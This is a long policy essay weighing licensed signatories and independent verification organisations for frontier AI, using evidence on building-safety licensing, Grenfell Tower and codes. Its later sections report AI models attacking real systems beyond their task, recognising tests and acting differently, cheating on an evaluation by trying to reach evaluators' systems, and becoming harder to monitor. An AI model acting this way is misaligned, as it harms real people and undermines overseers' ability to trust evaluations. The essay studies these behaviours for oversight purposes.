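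The International Building Code already uses private assessors in a similar way. For some critical work, such as high-strength bolting in a steel frame, the owner must hire a special inspection agency approved by the building official. The agency reports to both the official and the lead design professional. An IVO would have much the same relationship with the Department of Commerce and a developer. However, the building official can withhold a permit or a certificate of occupancy, while the department could stop a model only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

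Special inspections do not replace the architect's or engineer's seal. An IVO could likewise work alongside a licensed signatory inside the company. Suppose a developer weakens a data filter in February and its IVO next reports in June. A signatory with responsible control would have to know about the change in February and could object before the company trained a model on the data. The FRONTIER Act already requires the yearly auditor to assess whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to implement its framework. Congress could require one of those staff to hold a licence and sign.

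There is still a reasonable case for using independent verification organisations alone. A licence might not make senior staff independent enough to refuse a release they are responsible for delivering. An outside organisation can also gather more kinds of expertise than one signatory has. However, nobody inside the developer would then have a professional licence at stake.

### Who could do the work

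Industry groups doubt that enough competent assessors exist. In comments on the Massachusetts bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Software & Information Industry Association (CCIA and SIIA, 2026) wanted the state to establish first whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need a licence. Both groups represent technology companies that would rather avoid mandatory audits, but the questions are fair. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study for two organisations that generally favour stronger oversight, also described AI assurance as an emerging field.

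The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated the shortage. A very large developer would not need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one able to accept an engagement. An IVO could also subcontract specialist work, though it would remain responsible for the result. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number of licensed IVOs and whether they could meet demand.

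If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the first report might not appear until September 2029, more than two years later. The licensing rules would be due in late December 2027, and the first licence might follow in March 2028. Developers would then have until March 2029 to retain an IVO. If nobody qualified for a licence, the duty to retain an IVO would never begin.

Licensing one small IVO with room for a single client would start the countdown to the compliance deadline for every very large developer. Developers that could not find an assessor in time would have to break the law or rush to help a new one get licensed. The bill would work better if the duty began only once licensed IVOs had enough capacity for all the developers it covers.

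### What access can establish

Outside evaluators have often depended on whatever access a company chose to give them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026), Aswad asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that withheld necessary information could face daily fines, which would be an important improvement on voluntary arrangements.

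Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that good access may still produce weak evidence, and asks how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised evaluators access. This is difficult partly because, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology, tests often fail to measure what their designers intended, assessors cannot easily predict how people will use a model, and experts disagree about the main risks. A licence cannot solve these problems, but it can require an IVO to explain its methods to an expert panel before anyone relies on them, which is more scrutiny than most evaluators receive.

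Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but argues that oversight begins too late unless developers record their decisions as they make them. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. It does not expressly require developers to record their reasons for choosing one reward rule over another at the time they choose, so an assessor who arrives months later might find only the chosen rule.

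Even with good access, an audit can fail if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Center warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

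The FRONTIER Act is narrow in a different way, because a model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not count as a catastrophic risk. This limit is defensible in a law about catastrophes, provided nobody presents a favourable IVO report as proof that a model is safe in general.

### Independence from the industry

Avani Desai asked in Fortune who audits the AI auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). She was discussing a White House agreement with AI companies that relies on independent assessments. Her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance and would benefit from a requirement to use accredited assessors, but her question applies to any scheme that trusts outsiders without checking them.

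Bak-Coleman (2026) offers a more detailed criticism in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, which examines the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He argues that many of its members have ties to the industry through donors and through staff who move between evaluators and developers. He found that the rules cover an evaluator's current work for a developer but not recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. Donors may also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Whatever the rules, an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

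The FRONTIER Act could close several of these gaps. IVOs would have to report their funding and revenue, and to audit their staff and leaders for independence from the whole AI industry. They would lose their licences if a later change compromised that independence. But the bill leaves the definition of a conflict of interest to regulations, so officials would decide whether a job offer or a donor's shares counted as one.

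Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would have to choose between independence and expertise. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer or expect to. A five-year ban on hiring former developer employees would make IVOs more independent but might leave too few qualified staff to assess even a handful of companies. A shorter ban, with full disclosure of past employers and a rule against assessing any of them, would probably be a better start. Assessors might still be lenient with a developer they hoped to join, unless the rules also restricted where they could work next.

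## Has licensing made buildings safer?

Proposals to copy the architect's regime assume that it works. Large buildings in rich countries rarely collapse, and licensed people design most of them, but those countries also have detailed building codes and public inspectors. Illinois became the first American state to license architects in 1897, while cities were also tightening their fire and building codes. If deaths fell afterwards, licensing, the codes, the inspectors or better materials could explain it.

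Deaths from structural failures are also so rare that any effect of licensing on them is hard to measure. Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, compared three Dutch collections of structural failures, one of them drawn from a construction newspaper. The newspaper's cases included 43 deaths over 17 years, or about 2.5 a year. Suppose a reform cut that to two a year. Given ordinary chance variation, a researcher would need roughly 140 years of records before the reform and 140 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Most researchers therefore study errors instead of deaths.

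### Who makes the errors

Matousek and Schneider's 1976 survey of 800 cases of damage is the one later writers cite most. They traced 37% of cases to planning and design, 35% to construction and 5% to use or maintenance, and could not assign the rest to a single phase. *Design of safe timber structures* (Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues, 2007) summarises this survey alongside eight others. Across the nine, the share for design ranges from 19% to 55%. The surveys classify errors differently, so the exact percentages mean little, but designers and builders clearly both cause many failures. The three Dutch collections average about 35% for design and 30% for construction. In a separate paper on 127 failed timber structures, Frühwald attributed about half of the failures to the designer and a quarter to people on the building site.

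Matousek and Schneider also asked whether anyone had considered what set off the damage, such as an unusual load. In 68% of 723 cases, people had ignored it or considered it wrongly or insufficiently. In another 22%, someone had considered it and accepted the risk. A licensing examination might reduce the first group of errors, while the threat of losing a licence seems more relevant to the second.

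The engineer Dov Kaminetzky, whom Frühwald and colleagues cite, divides the causes of failure into ignorance, carelessness and greed. Education helps only with ignorance, while better supervision can help with all three, although Frühwald and colleagues warn that many control systems do not work as intended.

Whether a more competent designer can prevent a collapse depends on where the error occurs, as two Nordic roof failures in early 2003 illustrate. At the Ballerup arena in Denmark, two main roof trusses fell with no snow on them, mainly because of mistakes in the structural analysis. In Jyväskylä, Finland, four trusses in an exhibition hall collapsed two weeks after the hall opened. The failure began in a joint that had only 7 of its 33 dowels. A more competent designer might have prevented the first collapse, but the second resulted from a manufacturing error that only someone who examined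 the joint could have found.

These surveys can separate design errors from construction errors, but they cannot isolate the effect of licensing, because none of them compares licensed designers with unlicensed ones doing similar work. They are also biased, because the people involved often want to hide what went wrong and most of the data come from cases that somebody chose to report.

Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, reviewed 216 publications and noted that many studies attribute 60% to 90% of structural failures to human error. They think investigators stop too early when they conclude that human error was the cause. For example, a project with too little money for design checks will let through errors that a better-funded project would catch. In that case, blaming the engineer doesn't help anyone learn how to prevent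 the next failure.

In 2003, five balconies collapsed at a new apartment building in the Dutch city of Maastricht, killing two people. During construction, the builders had made the lowest balcony slab thinner to save money. Cracks appeared, and a steel support seemed to solve the problem. A criminal court fined the engineer of record €22,500 for not adequately checking a critical detail and not investigating further after the cracks appeared. The main contractor was acquitted. The engineer had been careless, but the decision to save money had also helped create the danger. A personal signature would address that only if the signatory also had the power to refuse the thinner slab.

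### What a second check catches

In another survey that Frühwald and colleagues summarise, Walker attributed 90% of failures to gross human errors that checking and supervision could reduce. Larger safety margins could have prevented the other 10%. These findings are a strong argument for checking, but they do not show how many errors an additional checker would find.

Direct counts disagree about how often building mistakes are caught before they cause damage. The Dutch system for confidential reports of building mistakes received 189 reports, over 80% of them from local building control officers and structural engineers. In 84% of these cases there was no damage, because somebody had noticed the mistake in time. *ACI Survey of Concrete Structure Errors* (Fraczek, 1979) collected 275 errors from North American consulting engineers and government agencies. About three-quarters were discovered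 through problems in the structure itself, including 39 collapses and 172 cases of cracking, leakage or other distress.

The difference probably comes from who reported the cases. Building control officers report what they catch on drawings and sites, whereas owners often call in a consultant after a crack appears. To calculate the share of errors that checks catch, researchers would also need to count the ones nobody noticed. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, so their combined 741 cases over two decades are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

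Some engineers have tried to measure directly how well checking works. Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, estimated how well people check their own work by having them reassess undergraduate engineering students' examination answers. For independent checks, they surveyed practising engineers. *Error control in member design* describes a simulation of one small task, designing a rafter for a steel-framed building. In the simulation, checks that were between 60% and 90% efficient improved reliability most, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error.

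If a design contains 100 errors and each check independently catches 60% of those remaining, two checks leave 16. If each catches 90%, they leave one. But real checkers are not fully independent, since two engineers who learned the same mistaken method will probably miss the same error. Checking a whole building is also far harder than checking a rafter.

*Challenges when enhancing the infrastructure* explains that Germany's approach to structural safety relies on independent design review and supervision of construction. The review engineer needs a particular qualification and acts as a trustee of the public administration. In effect, Germany gives an individual checker a public role similar to the one that supporters of independent verification organisations want to give a company.

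This evidence on checking doesn't depend on the original designer having a licence. It suggests competent, independent review prevents failures, but a regime could require that review without reserving design work for licensed professionals.

### Codes and enforcement

The effect of a building code is easier to isolate, because codes change on known dates and apply in some places but not others. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2021) compared homes of different ages that had faced the same American wildfires. Where California's wildfire standards applied, a home built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points (around 40%) less likely to burn down than one built in 1990.

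California does not require an architect for most wood-frame houses, so the code seems to have protected many buildings that no licensed professional had to design. These houses are probably the best evidence that one part of the building regime, the code, works without the others, although local officials still had to check permits and inspect the houses.

A building code may do little if nobody enforces it. Ambraseys and Bilham (2011) found in *Corruption kills* that 83% of deaths from building collapse in earthquakes over the previous 30 years occurred in countries that were unusually corrupt for their income. This is only a correlation, and such countries differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with builders there paying officials to overlook weak concrete.

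California could write a wildfire code because researchers already knew which roofs and vents let embers in. Researchers don't yet have settled knowledge of that kind about frontier AI.

### What economists have measured

Economists have tested licensing more directly, mostly outside construction. They disagree mainly about whether governments license occupations to protect customers who cannot judge quality or to protect practitioners from competition. In *Specialization and Regulation*, Law and Kim (2005) examined how licensing spread through eleven American occupations in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. They also studied how medical licensing affected entry, earnings, death rates and malpractice. They concluded that the evidence from that period fitted customer protection better than protection from competition.

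One of the clearest results on safety comes from childbirth. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared American states and cities that began to regulate midwives at different dates between 1900 and 1940, and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%. Untrained midwives were common then, and basic hygiene could save lives, so the licence enforced existing knowledge. Licensing can therefore improve safety, though perhaps only where the entry test covers something that works.

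Modern studies are less favourable. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared occupations that some states license and others do not. It estimated that licensing reduced the total benefit that workers and consumers got from an occupation by about 12%. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed workers, which suggests they saw some improvement in quality, but the extra amount they were willing to pay offset only about 80% of the increase in prices.

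Every state licenses architects, so a comparison of that kind cannot include them. It covers only occupations where the case for licensing is doubtful enough that states disagree. Licensing the people who design tall buildings could therefore still have a large benefit, even with an average loss of 12% across the occupations compared.

In *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues studied an online platform for hiring tradespeople to work on homes. Customers focused more on prices and reviews than on whether a professional had a verified licence. Stricter licensing laws were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with better ratings or more customers returning to the platform.

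Of these studies, this one is the closest to construction, and it counts against the claim that stricter licences generally produce better work. However, it uses customer ratings, and a builder's customers will notice a late start or a crooked shelf but not an undersized beam that may fail in 20 years. The main argument for licensing concerns these hidden defects, which the ratings don't measure.

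The licensed design professions have not supplied the missing evidence. The Alliance for Responsible Professional Licensing's *Testimony and Supporting Materials* (2022) argued for licensing before a Wisconsin legislative committee on behalf of bodies including NCARB, NCEES and NSPE. A study the Alliance had commissioned from Oxford Economics found that a licence in engineering, surveying, architecture, landscape architecture or accountancy was associated with average wage increases of 6.1% for women and 8.1% for members of minorities. On public protection, the Alliance's letter to the committee cited polls, including one in which 67% of voters thought that regulating education, examinations and experience protected consumers best.

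Higher wages are poor evidence of safety, because licensed architects might earn more either because they do better work or because the licence keeps competitors out. There appears to be no study that isolates the effect of licensing architects or structural engineers on building failures, injuries or deaths. Buildings have a good safety record under a system that includes licensing, but that record doesn't prove that licensing architects makes buildings safer.

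### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, had an architecture firm, written regulations and a public building control department. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread up the outside of the building through cladding that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment, and 72 people died. The *Phase 2 Report*, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published on 4 September 2024, described the disaster as the culmination of decades of failure by central government and the construction industry.

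The architects, Studio E, had no experience of recladding a high-rise residential building. The inquiry found that they failed to recognise the danger of the cladding panels, which had a flammable plastic core, and failed to warn their client. It concluded that this fell below the standard of a reasonably competent architect and that the firm bore "a very significant degree of responsibility for the disaster". The inquiry also criticised the main contractor, the cladding subcontractor and the fire engineers. Everyone involved in choosing the materials thought somebody else was responsible for the materials' safety.

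The local council's building control department issued a completion certificate without making sure that the design complied with the regulations. The government's guidance on external walls was unclear, and officials had not corrected it despite earlier warnings. Licensing, the code and inspection therefore all failed on the same building. Each safeguard was supposed to catch mistakes in the others, but each participant had a reason to assume that another had done the work.

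The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the manufacturers. Arconic, which made the panels, concealed from the market how badly they burned when fitted in the folded form used at Grenfell. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had a test wall built with fire-resistant boards in critical positions, and the wall passed. The company then marketed the insulation without mentioning the boards. Staff at the Building Research Establishment, the formerly public laboratory that ran the test, were complicit.

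An architect who relied on such data could have been misled without being careless. But in the inquiry's view, a competent architect would have known enough about the panels to object to them anyway. Similarly, if a developer's evaluation team or an outside laboratory arranged tests that a model was sure to pass, a licensed AI signatory's signature would protect the public only if the signatory knew enough to doubt the results.

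Grenfell also weakens the case for relying on outside verifiers alone. In England, developers could choose a private building inspector instead of the council, and councils competed for the work. The inquiry concluded that this commercial pressure conflicted with the duty to enforce the regulations. An independent verification organisation that an AI developer chooses and pays would face similar pressure.

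### Reforms after the fire

The inquiry recommended more professional regulation, including that the government recognise and protect fire engineering as a profession and license the main contractors that work on higher-risk buildings. For these buildings, a senior manager at the firm leading the design would have to state that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design as safe as the regulations required. A director or senior manager of the main contractor would personally undertake to take reasonable care during construction. The inquiry also asked the Architects Registration Board and the Royal Institute of British Architects to review whether their recent changes to training were enough.

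It also recommended a single construction regulator to replace a confusing collection of public bodies, and asked for an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should perform building control.

Parliament had already responded to an earlier review with the Building Safety Act 2022, which created a Building Safety Regulator. The regulator must approve the design of a new high-rise residential building before construction starts, and developers of these buildings can no longer choose who checks their work. Britain now also licenses individual building inspectors, who must register and demonstrate their competence. The Architects Registration Board gained the power to monitor architects' competence throughout their careers, but the law still protects only the architect's title.

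In February 2025, the government accepted all 58 of the inquiry's recommendations, nine of them only in principle. It agreed to create a single regulator but declined to have that regulator test and certify products, because the regulator would then be supervising its own work. The government published a more detailed plan for consultation in December 2025. In January 2026, it moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive into a separate body.

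Under the new checks, decisions on new high-rise designs were supposed to take 12 weeks, but in 2025 they often took more than six months. Britain's new regime is too recent for anyone to know whether it prevents fires, and because fires like Grenfell are so rare, there may not be enough data to tell for decades. The inquiry's support for personal statements is a judgement based on a very detailed investigation, but nobody has yet measured their effect.

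### Boards that protect their own members

Even a good licensing law depends on the board that applies it. Sharma, who wants to license AI engineers, accepts that professions sometimes use licensing to protect themselves. They may lower the standard of care, fail to enforce it, or keep competitors out without good reason.

Sharma's evidence comes mainly from medicine. One source she quotes says state medical boards are "understaffed, overworked and poorly funded", and lack the resources to monitor how doctors practise. Another describes discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". Sharma also recounts how doctors asked state legislatures to protect them from lawsuits. Some legislatures wrote practice guidelines into statutes. The guidelines went out of date, but patients could not challenge them as substandard.

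Entry rules can also be excessive. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and cosmetologists must train, on average, for ten times as many days as emergency medical technicians. Sharma argues that boards controlled by doctors have kept doctors scarce and required a doctor's involvement in care that others could provide.

She does not think this discredits licensing in general, because even its harshest critics accept that some licences are worth the cost. That is fair, but supporters have to meet the same standard of proof. Her evidence on medical boards suggests that a profession can have an impressive disciplinary code and rarely enforce it. The same may not be true of architecture, where building officials also see the work. But NCARB's draft law would likewise let practitioners hold most seats on a board.

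Sharma would give the AI board generous funding and make its disciplinary process transparent. Half the board's members would be people who do not practise AI engineering, including lay people with a particular interest in enforcement. A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could enforce the standards, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting. A separate agency would help most with under-enforcement, because its staff would not be judging their own colleagues.

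Her remedy for unjustified entry barriers is antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015, the Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by people practising the occupation it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The FTC can therefore challenge such a board if it excludes competitors without that supervision.

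But Sharma proposes a federal board, and antitrust law generally does not apply to federal agencies. Congress would probably have to explicitly apply antitrust law to the board, or let another body strike down its entry rules. Otherwise, a few frontier developers could fill the practitioners' seats with their own staff and write requirements that only people who had worked for them could meet.

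## Can anyone certify that a model meets its specification?

California's wildfire standards could protect houses because researchers already knew how embers get inside. To certify a frontier model with similar confidence, a signatory would need both public rules that define an acceptable model and a reliable way to test whether a particular checkpoint meets them. As of the end of 2026, governments have written only fragments of such rules. Testing is also difficult because a frontier model can often distinguish a test from ordinary use.

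### The missing code

An engineer who designs an apartment floor in the United States looks up the load it must carry, which neither the engineer nor the client chooses. The load for people and furniture is normally 40 pounds per square foot in an apartment and 50 in an office. The engineer chooses steel of a known strength, and during construction a laboratory crushes sample cylinders of the concrete to confirm that it is as strong as the drawings require.

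Frontier developers set most of their own limits, including the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. The EU Code of Practice requires measurable risk tiers but does not specify where to set them. European standards bodies are still drafting most of the technical standards meant to support the AI Act, and that work mainly concerns high-risk uses such as hiring. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which describes how an organisation should manage risk but lets it decide how much risk is tolerable.

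Voluntary standards may still matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, so a developer that ignored NIST's framework might struggle to defend itself. The paper cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo, and the court held that the owner should have fitted it. Courts might be less able to reject common practice in this way if they applied the customary standard of care to AI engineers.

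NIST's framework could help a court decide whether a developer had taken sensible steps. But a signatory couldn't use it to determine whether a model had passed, because it sets no numerical threshold like the 40 pounds per square foot that building codes require residential floors to support.

The FRONTIER Act could produce the beginnings of a code. Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary would then have to review them at least once a year, whereas most building codes change every three years. But the Act itself would require a framework only to explain how the developer identifies its own risk thresholds. The Under Secretary would decide whether to put numbers in the regulations, and which ones.

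### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The Act contains a general test of whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough. The model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion of benefits a year, and the only catastrophe it foresees is an attack that kills 10,000 people. American government agencies value the prevention of one death at very roughly $13 million, so the attack would count as a loss of $130 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the attack's yearly probability is below about 15%, so a model with a 10% chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths would pass.

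The Act doesn't prescribe this arithmetic, and an IVO could give deaths more weight. But any method that compares totals allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades working on safety-critical computer systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that how much risk people should tolerate is a social and political question. They point to Britain, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the Health and Safety Executive to publish how it makes such decisions. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the regulator proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000 a year. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe starts at almost the same number of deaths, yet the risk from the model in the example would be 500 times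 the British limit.

An IVO could measure some inputs to the comparison, such as how much a model helps novices plan a laboratory procedure, but not how many people will try to build a weapon next year or how the model will act in a situation nobody has thought to test. The Act also does not specify whose benefits count, over what period, or whether to include benefits that customers could get from a rival's safer model.

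These gaps matter most for the worst disasters. If the attack could kill 10 million people, the probability at which the example model stops passing falls to about one in 6,500 a year. No assessor can distinguish a probability of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 for such an event, so two careful IVOs could reach opposite conclusions and neither could show the other wrong.

The Act also mandates minimum requirements for assessments, which the Under Secretary could use to reduce the disagreement. A maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe would resemble a building code more than a comparison with benefits does, but assessors would still have to estimate the probability.

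### What aircraft engineers would ask for

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers approve a system such as an autopilot. They begin with the environment, including the weather, the sensors and the pilots. They write down what the system should do, search for hazards, and turn those hazards into safety requirements with acceptable failure rates. They then check that the requirements cover the hazards, repeating the work as new hazards appear. They specify how the system will work only after these steps. Finally, they verify that the finished system meets the specification and assemble everything into an assurance case, a broader version of a safety case.

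Almost every step is difficult for a frontier model. Nobody understands in detail how a trained model produces its behaviour, which undermines the later steps. The earlier steps are no easier, because the hazards depend on where customers will use the model, and the developer does not know this. The US Federal Aviation Administration avoids this second problem by certifying only whole aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves software only for a specific function in a specific aircraft.

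This supports dividing sign-off between the developer of a model and an organization that builds on it, such as a hospital making a diagnostic tool. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise want application developers to do much of the hazard analysis. They also want the makers of general models to study representative uses in detail, instead of only imagining the worst ones.

They report that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by software that failed to meet its specification. The failures came from requirements that had missed a hazard. Their main example is the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI followed the same pattern, a perfect certificate that a model met its specification would not address a larger danger, which is that the specification could be wrong.

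Aviation also demands failure rates that ordinary testing cannot establish. For the most serious hazards, the probability of failure must be below about one in a billion per hour. To show this by testing alone with 95% confidence, an engineer would need about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. An AI developer could in principle run a million copies of a model at once and finish in four months, which no aircraft manufacturer can do with aircraft. But the result would hold only for situations like those tested, and only if the model behaved the same way afterwards.

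Bloomfield and Rushby think methods such as random testing and red-teaming deliver "very low confidence" when applied to a learned model. They think assessors lack a theory for inferring anything useful about deployment from test measurements. Structural engineers have such a theory, so they can use tests on small samples of steel to predict how a 30-foot beam will bend.

Developers have since published longer and more structured arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, supports its assessment of misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) with eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. Each one alone establishes only that such misalignment is "unlikely"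 or "somewhat unlikely".

Four moderately reassuring arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But models that recognised tests could have misled Anthropic's assessments of both earlier and current models, so at least two of the four arguments may share a weakness. Anthropic lists unnoticed evaluation awareness among the limitations. The structure is still an advance, because an outsider can see which claim to challenge. But without a public limit, an outsider cannot tell whether "very unlikely" is good enough.

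### Why a written rule doesn't settle behaviour

A contractor can fit the exact steel bar that a drawing calls for, but a developer can only train a model towards a written rule, and models that learn different rules can get the same training score. Suppose a developer trains an agent to ask before deleting another team's backups. One version might learn to ask before any deletion it cannot reverse, while another might learn to ask whenever it sees the word "backup". Both would pass every test that used the word, but the second might delete a backup folder called "old copies" without asking. The developer could not have used the specification or the training scores to distinguish the two versions.

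Researchers have begun to measure how often models depart from their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) split these rules into more than 100 statements and generated prompts to test each one. It tested 16 models from six developers, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. This was a fairly lenient test, because a developer's model should at least satisfy a judge from the same company.

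In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for faults in the specifications themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two legitimate values, and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models disagreed substantially in over 70,000 cases. Among five OpenAI models, requests that caused high disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to make all five violate OpenAI's specification.

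Some of these violations were unavoidable because the rules conflicted. For example, an instruction to assume that users have good intentions can contradict a restriction on dangerous help. An architect would have to resolve such a contradiction before construction, but a developer can train a model on both rules without noticing that they conflict.

Three AI judges in the same study often disagreed about whether an answer complied. Their agreement score was about 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human experts might do better, but this is a poor basis for a certificate whose value depends on different checkers reaching the same answer. Both studies tested models and specifications that developers have since replaced, so their percentages may be out of date, but the conflicts between values will be harder to remove.

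An incident in July 2026 showed that a model can also correctly state that an action would do harm and then take it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations.

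Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The original incident included an attempted supply-chain attack, which compromises software or services that other people rely on. In the simulations, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent.

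A signatory therefore cannot test whether a model follows its rules by asking it about them, however good its answers are. Such an exam works moderately well for human professionals because a licence gives them a reason to act on what they know.

### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a steel bar, a frontier model may behave differently when it is being inspected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

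A certificate based on tests is much weaker if the model often suspects that it is being tested. A thousand tasks without a failure would normally rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% on similar tasks. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%. At that rate of suspicion, the checker would need 25,000 tasks to get back to 0.3%. Even then, the tasks that didn't arouse suspicion might differ from ordinary work in other ways.

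That calculation is pessimistic, because a model may suspect it is being tested and behave normally anyway. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for this. If Anthropic has succeeded, all thousand tasks count as evidence. The important quantity is therefore how much this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and developers have published little about it.

The best available figures come from Anthropic's audits of its own models, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity. The investigator found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating whether this awareness made the models behave better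 or worse, or by how much.

The AISI incident suggests that a model can behave worse, rather than better, when it thinks it is in a test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Bad behaviour in a test could therefore overstate the danger if the model would stop once it believed the people were real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to excuse such behaviour on these grounds and to treat it as important evidence of misalignment. This advice is sensible because the people in the July incident were real.

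Models sometimes cheat in tests of ability as well. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a cyber evaluation that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. AISI counts cheating with an automated monitor that may miss some cases, so it treats its totals as lower bounds.

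Evaluators can improve their tests by building tasks from real work, removing clues that give a test away, and comparing results when the model is suspicious with results when it is not. But developers improve their models at the same time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A signatory could still report test results honestly, but would have to state how often the model suspected a test and either what effect this had or that nobody had measured it.

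### Looking inside the model

If behaviour in tests is doubtful evidence, a signatory might want to inspect the model directly, as an engineer might X-ray a weld. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. For years, some hoped to reverse-engineer a whole network, which would let an expert check a model's mechanisms against its specification.

The leading teams have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's researchers announced their change of direction in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues). *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because developers increasingly need to investigate misbehaviour and catch it as it happens.

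Lindsey is also concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future, because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

One promising method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train two copies of a model together. The first puts a pattern of internal activity into words, and the second tries to rebuild the pattern from that description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the pattern. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention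 this.

Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but these may still be false or incomplete, so the researchers confirmed their main findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without it.

That experiment suggests a test a signatory could use. Weld inspectors check their equipment on samples with known flaws, and an AI laboratory could likewise train a hundred models with hidden faults and count how many its inspectors find. If they found 80, a signatory who reported a clean inspection could add that the same method catches about 80% of planted faults. But faults that arise naturally in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

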